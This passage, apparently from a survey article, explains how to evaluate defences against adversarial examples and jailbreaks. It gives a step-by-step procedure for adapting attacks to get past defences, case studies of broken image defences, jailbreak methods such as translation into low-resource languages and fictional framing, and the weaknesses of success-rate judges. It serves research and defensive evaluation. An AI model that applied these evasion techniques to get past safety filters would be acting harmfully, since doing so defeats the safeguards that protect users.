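A limit on attempts is realistic only if somebody enforces it. A company that suspends an account after ten blocked requests can reasonably test its chatbot against ten attempts, if the attacker can't just open another account. A limit isn't realistic for a model that the attacker has downloaded, because nobody can count the attempts.

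## Testing a defence with attacks designed against it

A defence that stops every known attack can still fail against an adaptive attack, which is designed to beat that particular defence. Carlini and colleagues therefore consider testing with adaptive attacks the most important part of any paper that proposes a defence. In 2018 and 2020, two teams used such attacks to get past 20 of 22 published defences against adversarial examples, at least partly. Some of the checks that exposed these failures do not work on text, which makes the figures for jailbreak defences harder to trust.

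### A malware detector from 2013

In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and then tried to evade it. Their most aggressive method worked on 0.025% of the malicious files. They suspected that the nonlinear detector's complicated transformation of the data hid the features an attacker would need to change, but admitted they had no rigorous explanation for the result.

Biggio and Roli quote this passage in *Wild Patterns* because the suspicion turned out to be wrong. The attack suited linear classifiers but was too crude for a nonlinear one. An attacker could follow the gradient without undoing the complicated transformation, as Biggio, Roli and their colleagues did in their 2013 paper. Šrndić and Laskov later used that method to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

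The original figure may well have been accurate, but it reflected the weakness of the attack. Carlini and colleagues extend this point to every standard attack. Researchers developed and tuned these attacks on existing defences, so there is a good chance they will work badly on a new defence for reasons unrelated to its security. A defence has to withstand them, but Carlini and colleagues consider such a test "of very limited utility".

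The reviews also describe why researchers misjudge their own defences. The only evidence that no attack works is that people tried hard to find one and failed. The designer is often the person best placed to try, but has spent a long time hoping that the defence will hold. Attacks also often fail because the tester made a correctable mistake, and a faulty attack gives the same encouraging result as a strong defence.

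### A procedure for attacking a new defence

The items about attacks on the 2019 checklist add up to a procedure:

1. Attack the whole system. If a defence cleans up a picture before classifying it, the attack has to allow for the cleaning. The tester assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works, as Kerckhoffs' principle requires.
2. Ask why the known attacks fail, and change them accordingly. Often this means choosing a different quantity for the attack to maximize.
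3. Check for gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the inputs that fool the model.
4. Double the number of steps. If the longer attack succeeds more often, the shorter one stopped too early. White-box attacks on common sets of photographs generally need no more than 1,000 steps, but one defence took a million.
5. If the defence uses random numbers, repeat each step of the attack with many different draws. Also try fixing the numbers at one value. An attack that fails even then is probably faulty.
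6. Remove the defence's components one at a time. If the model still resists after the tester has removed everything meant to protect it, some other component is probably interfering with the attack.
7. Confirm that the attack works on a similar model with no defence. A tester who has invented a new attack should also try it on defences that others have already broken.

Gradient masking hides the gradient that an attack follows to find inputs that fool the model, but it doesn't remove those inputs. The attack is like someone walking downhill in fog by feeling the slope underfoot. If a defence turns the slope into a staircase with wide steps, the ground feels flat almost everywhere and the walker gets stuck, although the stairs still lead down.

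Several symptoms can reveal that a gradient attack is missing adversarial examples. An attack that takes many small steps should beat one that takes a single step, and random guessing should not find examples that the gradient attack missed. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying several hundred thousand random changes on about a hundred inputs. They also recommend attacks that use no gradients, including at least one that uses only the model's final answer. In 2019, however, these attacks did poorly against defences that use random numbers.

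Running many attacks does not help if they are nearly the same. Two of the most popular gradient attacks on images differ mainly in whether they begin with a random step. Another common attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes only one step. Its inventors wanted to demonstrate a theory about neural networks and never meant it as a serious test of a defence.

### Nine defences from one conference

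*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference. It covered those whose designers claimed resistance to an attacker with full knowledge but offered no mathematical proof. The nine include a detection method that its designers had not intended as a defence. Athalye and colleagues rebuilt the defences and attacked them under their designers' stated threat models. According to the later guidelines, the rebuilding took five times as long as the attacks.

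Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. The team defeated six completely and one partly.

One of the seven was thermometer encoding, which replaces the brightness of each pixel with a row of switches. With ten switches, a brightness of 0.66 turns on the first six. A slight change in brightness usually flips no switch, so an attack has no slope to follow. The designers combined this with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. Their results included a warning sign, because a black-box attack had cut accuracy to 67%, lower than their white-box attack had.

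Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding's switches when computing the model's answer but replaced them with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient. This attack reduced accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding achieved about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the model weaker.

The same trick is simplest when a defence cleans a picture with some function $g$ that changes it very little. If $g(x) \approx x$, the attacker can treat the cleaning as if it did nothing to the slope:

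$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z) \Big|_{z = g(x)}$$

The symbol $\nabla$ stands for the gradient. The approximation is slightly wrong at each step, so the attack may need more steps.

Another defence randomly resized each picture and added a random border. Its designers tested it with attacks prepared for a few fixed patterns, the strongest of which left 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues did not need to cover every pattern. They estimated the average gradient from a sample of random draws $r_1, \dots, r_n$:

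$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_r \big[ f_r(x) \big] \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f_{r_i}(x)$$

Accuracy fell to zero, even though an attack counted as successful only if the classifier got the picture wrong ten times out of ten.

The two defences that did not mask gradients were both forms of adversarial training. In the version by Madry and colleagues, the designer looks for the parameters $w$ that minimize the worst loss an attacker can cause:

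$$\min_{w} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{x' : \, d(x,x') \le \epsilon} L\big(f_w(x'), y\big) \Big]$$

Adversarial training alternates between attacking the current model and adjusting its parameters to classify the altered pictures correctly. A model trained this way kept 47% accuracy under attack, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove its designers' claims.

### Thirteen defences that had passed adaptive tests

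Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. But when they selected thirteen recent defences, each built on a different idea, from three leading conferences, they got past all of them using existing techniques. Many designers had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without working out how to change it for their own.

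One of the thirteen defences masked gradients on purpose. It kept only the strongest signals in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero, so that tiny changes to a picture made the scores jump. Its designers had run some attacks for only 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues first ran a standard attack for 400 steps and saw that it found adversarial examples more or less by luck. They then averaged the slope over 20,000 random points around each picture, which smoothed out the jumps. This new attack reduced the defence's accuracy, when combined with adversarial training, from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%.

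Another defence tried to detect adversarial examples by adding random noise to a picture and measuring how the classifier's scores changed. Its designers claimed a detection rate of 71.4%. The detector could spot pictures from existing attacks because they were either very near the border between two classes or classified with unusually high confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered a picture until its scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. The final version of their attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught none of the altered pictures.

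Two cases show the value of removing a defence's components. One defence computed $\log(\exp(y))$ near the end, which in exact arithmetic equals $y$. On a computer it made the gradients unstable, and the defence failed once the team removed it. In the other case, the team removed a step that randomly hid parts of a picture and reconstructed them. The remaining classifier was more robust than an ordinary one, and the team could not reduce its accuracy below 10%. Training on the damaged pictures had apparently helped a little, as the designers had thought it might.

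| Defence | Re-evaluated in | Accuracy under attack, as first reported | Accuracy under the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 2018 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and borders | 2018 | 32.8% | 0% |
| Rebuilding pictures to look more typical (PixelDefend) | 2018 | 46% | 9% |
| Keeping only the strongest signals, with adversarial training | 2020 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
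| Adversarially trained detectors, used to check a classifier | 2020 | 30% | 11% |
| Adversarially trained detectors, used as the classifier | 2020 | 55% | 37% |

The data sets and attack budgets differ, so the rows say little about which defence is better.

The last two rows come from a single paper, whose evaluation Tramèr and colleagues admired and whose defence they initially expected to survive. Its designers had written an attack for it, but in one version the attack maximized the score of the most confident wrong detector. That score can rise without changing the answer if every detector's score rises equally. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one wrong class at a time and kept the best result. The defence lost much of its reported robustness but did not collapse.

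Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences as illustrations, so the result does not estimate how often published defences fail. Because Nicholas Carlini co-wrote both re-evaluations and the guidelines, independent checks matter. Both teams published their code, and the designers of twelve of the thirteen defences in the second study confirmed that the attacks worked.

### Why ticking the boxes is not enough

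The 2019 checklist begins by warning readers not to follow it mindlessly, and it predicts that the common mistakes will change. The 2020 study supports this prediction. By then, almost all researchers reported using adaptive attacks, but often the attacks were not really adapted to the defence.

Tramèr and colleagues explain why no fixed set of attacks is enough to test a defence. For any attack, someone can build an otherwise useless defence that stops it. A list of past attacks, including adaptive attacks on past defences, is therefore only a sanity check. Automated testing has the same limitation. AutoAttack, the best automatic tool of the time, was tried on four of the thirteen defences, and on two of them it only partly succeeded where the hand-designed attacks succeeded completely.

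What each checklist item requires also depends on the defence. *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) proposed a form of adversarial training in which a second neural network learns to produce the altered pictures. One item on the checklist is not to test a model only with the attack used to train it. Here that attack is a network that makes its changes in one or two steps, so testing with another quick attack would meet the item's wording but not its purpose. A more useful test would run an attack with many steps from many random starting points, to look for changes that the second network never learned to make.

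Carlini and colleagues wanted outsiders to repeat the tests even if a defence paper followed all their advice. They estimated that only one paper re-evaluated older defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

### Where image defences stand now

According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training is still the defence that holds up best in adaptive tests. But it becomes harder to use as models grow, protects poorly against kinds of change it wasn't trained on, and lowers accuracy on ordinary images. The paper finds no defence for the image-and-text systems now in use that scales, comes with a proof, and is robust in practice.

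Proofs of robustness avoid the problem of weak attacks, but Carlini and colleagues point out that a typical proof covers only a particular set of pictures. Attackers can also use methods that a proof does not cover. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, describes the "Shadow Attack", which Ghiasi and colleagues designed to break defences backed by such proofs.

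Carlini reviewed the field's record in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems behave as people intend. He showed the best accuracy achieved under attack on a standard set of small photographs. In 2020, accuracy seemed to be rising steadily enough to reach about 90% within a few years, but it levelled off over the next four years, even though researchers had by then written some 9,000 papers on the subject.

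Carlini also demonstrated an attack on a recent defence from a top security conference. The model was 92% accurate on ordinary pictures, and the designers' own attack increased its accuracy. He changed one character in the code, which reversed the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%. The designers' paper offered an explanation for the increase, but under the guidelines they should have paused the evaluation until somebody found the fault.

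### Which checks work on language models

Carlini told his audience that he could find out within two days whether a defence for an image classifier worked, but he did not think anybody could do that for a language model defence. Attacking an image classifier uses the same mathematics as training it, except that the attacker makes small adjustments to the picture instead of the parameters, and text cannot be adjusted in such small steps.

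For images, one of the most useful signs of gradient masking is a black-box attack that beats a white-box attack. This sign is less reliable for language models because gradient-guided searches over text are close to random search, according to Rando and colleagues. A person typing into a chatbot may therefore beat a program with full access to the model even if the defence masks nothing. An attacker with full access can still do everything an outsider can, so the true worst case is at least as bad as what the outsider achieves, but testers lack the tools to find it.

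| Check | Does it carry over to language models? |
|---|---|
| Attack the whole system | Yes, including any filters on the prompt and the response |
| Double the effort | Yes, counted in queries, attempts or hours of human work |
| Average over random numbers | Yes, and the model's own choice of words is usually random too |
| Remove components one at a time | Yes, but outsiders can rarely do this to a commercial chatbot |
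| Attack an undefended model | Yes, if that model has had ordinary safety training and refuses plain requests |
| White-box attacks should beat black-box attacks | Not with present methods |
| An attacker with no limits should always succeed | No |

The last check does not work for jailbreaks because they have no equivalent of swapping in a picture from another class. Even an unlimited attacker would genuinely fail against a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge or refuses every request.

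The check on undefended models is useful because an attack that works on one model can fail on another. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tried 19 attacks on six models before adding any defence. Within the same limit of 15 queries, one attack succeeded on all 100 harmful requests with Llama 3 but on only 2 with the older Llama 2. A tester who had only that attack would have concluded that Llama 2 was nearly immune, but another attack succeeded on 97 of the requests with Llama 2.

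For language models, an adaptive test has to combine several kinds of search with skilled people who know how the defence works and have time to experiment. Researchers who have adapted attacks to recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection have got past most of them, including many that were originally reported to stop almost all attacks.

Some newer defences look for signs of harmful behaviour in a language model's internal signals and try to suppress that behaviour. Rando and colleagues compare them to earlier methods that detected adversarial images in a similar way. New attacks defeated those detectors, and attacks have already exposed weaknesses in the language model defences too.

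The guidelines' point about worst cases applies even to an alignment researcher who does not care about attackers. Carlini argued that if someone deliberately trying to make a model deceive its user cannot do it, the model is unlikely to do so by accident. He advised the audience to choose problems they could solve without first solving adversarial examples, though he did not say which ones. In answer to a question, he allowed that text might be easier to defend than images because there are far fewer possible inputs, but he worried that nobody would be able to tell whether a defence had succeeded.

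### Combining several defences

Companies often put several imperfect filters around a model, so testing each one alone may understate the protection. Luo and Han then tested 15 defences individually and in combination. They considered only attackers who type a single prompt and see only the reply. They gave each attack the same number of queries against the defended models as before.

No single defence was best in every respect. For systems where security matters most, they recommend combining two filters on the prompt, a step that modifies the prompt, and three filters on the response. This combination cut the success of five representative attacks by an average of 97.4% on two older models. At that rate, an attack that had worked on 90 out of 100 requests would work on about two. On two newer models and a larger set of harmful requests, the reductions were 100% and 96.3%.

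Luo and Han chose the five attacks because they had done well against undefended models. One is called Adaptive, but they chose it for the same reason. They acknowledge that they may have missed attacks aimed at particular defences. They didn't test every attack against every defence because that would take too many resources, and they didn't choose attacks to suit each defence because that might look like cherry-picking.

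That reasoning is sound for a comparison. If one filter had faced a week of expert attacks and another an afternoon, the ranking would partly reflect the testers' effort. It does not support a claim about security, because a real attacker will pick whatever works best against the filters in use. Research on images gives some reason for doubt. Athalye and colleagues, citing He and colleagues, write that a combination of defences is usually not much stronger than its strongest part. Text filters could turn out differently, since one prompt has to get past all of them and the response has to pass as well. To find out, somebody would have to attack the full combination knowing what is in it.

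Luo and Han also left the most advanced commercial models out of the main study, partly because the attacks rarely worked on them in trial runs. This low success rate has the same weakness as the 0.025% figure from 2013.

### How surveys handle adaptive tests

Carlini and colleagues argue that if a paper reported 99% accuracy for a defence and a later attack reduced it to 80%, anyone who discusses the defence afterwards should report 80%, because the first figure was wrong. A survey that copies results from the papers that proposed the defences breaks this rule whenever a defence has since been re-evaluated.

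Surveys of image classifiers have adopted much of this advice. Machado and colleagues, for example, list the work that later broke each defence. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* explains why researchers now expect defences to be tested with adaptive attacks. It also reports that thirteen defences failed even though they had been tested this way, and repeats the advice to design each attack by hand.

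The jailbreak surveys present adaptive attacks mostly as examples. Dong and colleagues mention a joint attack on Llama Guard and the model it protects. Yi and colleagues include PRP but list it among the attacks, so a reader of the defences section could easily miss it. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* reports Jain and colleagues' finding about how much computation adaptive attacks require.

Wang and colleagues tested guardrails themselves instead of relying on published figures, which removes one source of error. But their classification omits the attacker's knowledge of the guardrail, so readers cannot use it to tell whether a low success rate came from a strong filter or from attacks designed for something else.

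A reader of the original paper on a defence should check whether the attacks were designed before or after the defence. Athalye and colleagues count an attack as adaptive only if the tester constructed it after the design was final. If the designers changed the defence in response to the test, they need to attack the new version too. The reader should then look for later papers that attack the same defence, since these may give a lower figure for its robustness.

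## Scoring attacks and comparing success rates

Most jailbreak papers report an attack success rate, and readers use it to rank attacks, models and defences. One attack in a 2026 study scored 96.0% or 2.7%, depending on the judge. The 2019 guidelines' rules for reporting such results still make sense for jailbreaks, but they work best where scoring produces almost no errors, as it does for image classifiers.

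### The formula

Yi and colleagues give the usual definition:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{N_{\text{success}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $N_{\text{total}}$ is the number of jailbreak prompts and $N_{\text{success}}$ is the number that worked. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on what counts as success. The formula also does not specify how many attempts to allow per request or which requests to include.

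Suppose a tester turns one harmful request into ten jailbreak prompts and only one of them works. The success rate is 10% if the tester counts prompts and 100% if the tester counts requests. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published rates generally count requests, although the name "attack success rate" suggests that they count attacks. A tester can therefore raise the rate by allowing more attempts per request.

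Success rates also depend on the choice of requests. In AdvBench, a popular set of 520 requests, 24 ask for bomb-making instructions, according to Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. Other sets include questions that a model may answer without breaking any rule. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 "harmful" requests that Chu and colleagues had written to test compliance with companies' usage policies. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. Two were clearly allowed, and seven were borderline. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% in that category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but those rates are weak evidence about safety if most of the answers were allowed.

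Readers may not be able to tell which requests a tester used from the benchmark's name alone. Yi and colleagues list StrongREJECT as having 346 questions, but Souly and colleagues describe a set of 313.

### Keyword rules, model judges and graded scores

Researchers judge attacks with the early keyword rule, which looks only for refusal phrases, and with language models that return either a verdict or a score.

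StrongREJECT gives a graded score. A language model decides whether the response is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

A response that doesn't refuse and gets 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.625, the average of its rescaled ratings of 0.75 and 0.5. A refusal scores 0, as does a completely vague and unconvincing response. To turn these scores into a success rate, evaluators still have to pick a threshold, often 0.5.

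Souly and colleagues compared nine automatic judges with human labellers. Five labellers rated 1,361 responses from four models to 60 of the requests, and the researchers took the median rating as the right answer. Seven of the judges appear below, with all scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Judge | Average overestimate | Average size of error | Agreement on ranking of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 0.48 | 0.58 | −0.39 |
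| GPT-4 with a harmfulness scale | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| The judge from PAIR | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench's classifier | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, as instructions to a model | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT, as a small trained model | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |

The last column is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the judge puts the attacks in the same order as people do and −1 if it reverses that order. For the search for refusal phrases, the correlation was negative. The comparison somewhat favours StrongREJECT, because its designers asked the labellers how far a response helps an attacker, which is what they built StrongREJECT to measure, whereas OpenAI's filter, for example, was built for a different purpose.

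The older judges overestimated so much because the jailbreaks that best overcome refusals also tend to make models less capable, according to Souly and colleagues. They tried 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model whose developers had trained it to undo its safety training. Dolphin answers harmful requests without a jailbreak, so any change in its scores had to come from the quality of its answers. The jailbreaks that best got other models to respond tended to lower Dolphin's scores. They also lowered GPT-4o's scores on a test of harmless multiple-choice questions.

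Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how far this can distort a ranking. They tested eight attacks on three small open models with 50 requests. One attack translates the request into a language for which models have little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. A search for refusal phrases counted 144 successes in 150 cases, which ranked this attack first of the eight. A language model that followed StrongREJECT's instructions counted only 4, which ranked it last. For one model, 31 of the 50 responses that Nguyen and colleagues reviewed just translated the request back into English, which is neither a refusal nor any help to an attacker.

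A judge that is stricter than another on one attack may be more lenient on a different one. A third judge in the study, a trained classifier, gave the translation attack a 62.7% success rate but found no successes for DeepInception, an attack that uses fictional scenes. The StrongREJECT-style judge gave DeepInception 37.3%. Nguyen and colleagues did not check that judge against human labels, so its figures are not necessarily correct.

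### How well judges agree with people

A judge's quality depends on both precision, the share of flagged responses that really are jailbreaks, and recall, the share of real jailbreaks that it flags. Gao (2026) measured both in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, using 596 responses that people had labelled for HarmBench. A dedicated classifier had a precision of 83.5% and a recall of 97.4%. Three general language models acting as judges had precision between 81% and 94%, but their recall ranged from 6% to 65%.

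Gao also added harmless framing around harmful responses without altering the harmful text. This changed the general models' verdicts in 57% to 100% of cases. A judge can therefore rate a model as safe just because it puts an apology before a harmful answer.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges, including HarmBench's classifier, with human labels for 6,642 responses and found much worse results, with accuracy close to chance. But people labelled only responses that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals, and those are easy to judge. The result shows that judges struggle to tell successful attacks from failures that look successful, and it doesn't contradict the better figures for ordinary mixtures of responses. The paper's counts imply that about 22% of the flagged responses were harmful, but its printed percentage is 78%.

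The labellers in that study also used a different standard from the one Souly and colleagues used. They looked for willingness to comply, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful.

Using several judges doesn't solve the problem. Yi and colleagues describe JailbreakEval, a toolkit that can combine judges by voting. But in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, panels of judges were sometimes nearly unanimous and still wrong because they shared weaknesses. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks that span several messages, reports that two recent judges also differed by about 30% on the success rates for the same two models.

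### What judge errors do to a success rate

Suppose 5% of attacks truly succeed, and the judge mislabels 10% of successes and 10% of failures. Out of 1,000 attacks, 50 succeed and 950 fail. The judge correctly flags 45 of the successes and wrongly flags 95 of the failures, so the measured rate is 14%, almost three times the true one. Only 45 of the 140 flagged attacks, or 32%, actually succeeded.

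Chouldechova and colleagues give the general formula. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, $t$ the share of successes that the judge flags and $u$ the share of failures that it wrongly flags, then on average

$$\text{measured rate} = t\alpha + u(1 - \alpha)$$

With the numbers above, this is $0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95 = 0.14$. With the same judge, the measured rate would be 58% for an attack whose true rate was 60%, which is close enough for most purposes, but 10% for an attack that never worked. Judge errors therefore matter most in tests of strong defences, where nearly all attacks fail.

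Anyone who knows $t$ and $u$ from a human-labelled sample can solve the equation for the true rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{measured rate} - u}{t - u} = \frac{0.14 - 0.10}{0.90 - 0.10} = 0.05$$

*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, which multiplies the measured rate by the judge's precision. In the example, this gives 4.5%. It removes the false alarms but doesn't add back the successes the judge missed. In one of the paper's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest measured rate but the lowest corrected rate. This attack tries many slightly altered versions of a request and keeps the response a judge rates most harmful.

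False alarms inflate the measured success rate of attacks of this kind. If a judge wrongly flags 10% of failed responses as successes, independently, the chance that it flags at least one of ten failures is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

A judge can also distort a comparison between two models when it is equally accurate on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks truly succeed half the time on both models, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the responses from each. Yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%, which happens if the judge flags 76% of successes and 16% of failures on the first model, but 90% and 30% on the second. Something similar occurred with Claude 2.1, which had an unusual way of responding safely that judges often labeled harmful.

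### Taking the best attack on each request

The guidelines by Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting results "per example". For each input, the tester finds out whether any of the attacks works, and only then averages over the inputs. Let $s(a, x)$ be 1 if attack $a$ breaks request $x$ and 0 otherwise. For $n$ requests, the per-example rate is

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{x} \max_{a} \, s(a, x) \qquad \text{instead of} \qquad \max_{a} \, \frac{1}{n} \sum_{x} s(a, x)$$

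Suppose a tester has ten requests and two attacks:

| Request | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | | 60% |
| Attack B | | | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | 50% |
| Either attack | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | 90% |

Attack A has the highest success rate, at 60%, but the model withstands every attack on only one request in ten. An attacker who wants an answer to request 8 will not keep using attack A just because its average is higher.

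Scoring each defence against the best attack on each input gives it a single figure, which can be compared across defences that face the same threat model. This prevents a common but uninformative comparison, in which one defence does better against attack A and another does better against attack B.

For image classifiers, Carlini and colleagues noted that the strongest single attack often comes very close to the figure obtained by taking the best attack on each example. For jailbreaks, the gap can be large. Souly and colleagues tried 37 jailbreaks on three models, and none averaged more than 0.74 on the StrongREJECT scale. Taking the best jailbreak for each request raised the averages to 0.95 for GPT-4o, 0.99 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.96 for Llama 3.1.

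The older per-example rule has a weakness with jailbreaks that it did not have with images, because taking the highest of 37 scores favours responses that the judge overrated. Part of the gap may come from the judge's errors, so testers who follow this rule should have people check the highest-scoring response to each request, but only that one.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare, and each must measure its quantity accurately. To illustrate the first condition, they note that nobody would call a new treatment better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one.

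A well-known paper by Huang and colleagues reported that their attack, which varies the settings a model uses to pick its words, succeeded on 89% of requests, against 31% for GCG, the gradient-based attack by Zou and colleagues. But GCG got one response per request, while their attack generated 392 and used a scoring model to select the best. With that many tries, even a request that rarely succeeds would usually succeed at least once, so the comparison cannot show which attack is better.

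As a baseline, Chouldechova and colleagues sent unaltered requests to a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, 50 times each, with its word choice set to be very random. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in the study by Chu and colleagues had scored 88% on that model with about 50 attempts per request. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the jailbreak's apparent effectiveness came from repetition.

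Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing the number and arrangement of attempts. On one model, an attack that rewrites the request scored 64% with up to 25 attempts, and DeepInception scored 32% with one. With at most five responses each, the rewriting attack fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. The rewriting attack also went from five starting points to one, so the number of responses may explain only part of the change. They recommend reporting success rates at several attempt budgets and giving unaltered requests the same number of attempts as the attack.

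Even with equal budgets, which of two models appears safer can depend on the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues. A rule-based judge scored its success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT scored it at 64% and 36%.

### Errors at each stage of a test

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, looked for sources of error in the requests, the attacks and the scoring.

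Most sets of harmful requests contain 100 to 500 requests, and researchers often use only part of a set, sometimes as few as 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the measured success rate is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%. That interval accounts only for chance in which requests were sampled, not for errors by the judge or differences between the test requests and what people ask in practice.

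How an attack is set up makes a larger difference. Beyer and colleagues found that GCG succeeded against Llama 2 on 91% of requests with an invisible space character that the model expects at the start of its reply, and on 63% without it. They then tried several reasonable setups of the same attack against Llama 3.1. When the model had a system prompt, the success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, depending on details such as the numerical precision of the model's parameters. Papers often omit such details, so a researcher could easily mistake a difference of this size for the effect of a new defence.

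Beyer and colleagues ran ten attacks on 25 models and scored more than five million responses with two common judges, HarmBench's classifier and the small StrongREJECT model. StrongREJECT gave lower success rates, as its stricter definition would suggest, but the gap varied. It reached 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models, which is enough to change a ranking. The comparison had no human labels, so it cannot show which judge was more accurate.

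They also re-examined a comparison of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet by Guan and colleagues (2024). By counting pixels on a chart, they estimated that an automatic judge had rated o1's responses safe for 87.5% of 313 harmful requests and Claude's for 78.9%. If the models were equally safe, a gap at least that large would occur by chance only about four times in a thousand. But human reviewers rated 92% of o1's responses and 90% of Claude's as safe, and chance would produce a gap of at least that size more than a third of the time. The automatic judge had underestimated Claude's safety rate by about 11 points and o1's by about 4.5.

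Beyer and colleagues consider several objections. Attacks on language models can take hundreds of thousands of queries per request, so demanding larger sets of requests could shut out university researchers. Small sets are also enough to reveal a large effect, and image generation improved quickly even though its researchers used criticised metrics. These points are reasonable for deciding which ideas to pursue, but they don't help someone choose between two defences whose success rates differ by five points.

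One remedy is to share code, because if two teams run the same implementation, a stray space character can't explain a difference between their results. Beyer and several of his co-authors later released AdversariaLLM, a toolbox for research on the robustness of language models, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* used its versions of the attacks. Earlier toolboxes had the same aim, but according to Beyer and colleagues, many researchers avoided them because they were inflexible, unreliable or too complicated. Universities also give little credit for maintaining such software.

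### Corrected figures, settings and release

The guidelines' rule that a broken defence should be reported with its corrected figure applies equally to attacks. Yong and colleagues reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded 43% of the time against GPT-4. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, they got mostly empty or incoherent responses. A survey that still quotes 43% should mention the failed reproduction. Corrections are easier to find if somebody collects them, as the website RobustML did for image defences.

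Carlini and colleagues also ask researchers to list every attack they tried, with its settings, especially the number of steps. They prefer a short table of varied attacks, each carefully adapted to the defence, to a long table of similar, unadapted ones. For jailbreaks, the settings listed should also include the system prompt, the sampling settings, the number of attempts, the judge and its instructions, and how the tester chose among several responses.

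The last of these rules is to release the full source code and the trained model, because even careful evaluations can contain subtle mistakes that only outsiders will find. The released model should be the one the researchers tested, and a one-line script should run the whole defence on a single input.

This rule is harder to follow for jailbreaks. An image that makes a classifier confuse a cat with a dog doesn't help anyone commit a crime, but anyone can copy and use a working jailbreak prompt, and the model's response may itself be dangerous. Withholding the prompt and response protects the public but prevents outsiders from checking whether the attack worked. Jailbreak research has a poor record of judging this correctly, as the Scots Gaelic case shows.

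Souly and colleagues avoided part of the conflict by choosing questions that somebody with internet access could answer well within an hour, so publishing a model's responses gives away little. But such questions can't show whether a model would reveal something hard to find. Nguyen and colleagues left harmful responses out of their paper and advise anyone releasing test records to keep what is needed for checking but handle sensitive outputs with care. JailbreakBench is more open and publishes a collection of jailbreak prompts.

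A reasonable compromise depends on what outsiders need to check. To check the scoring, they need the requests, the judge's instructions and the responses, but not the attack prompts. To check a defence, they need its code and model. Only someone repeating the attack needs working prompts, which researchers could share privately or withhold until the company has had time to react. Waiting helps less with open models, because copies already downloaded stay vulnerable.

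### What the surveys and benchmarks do

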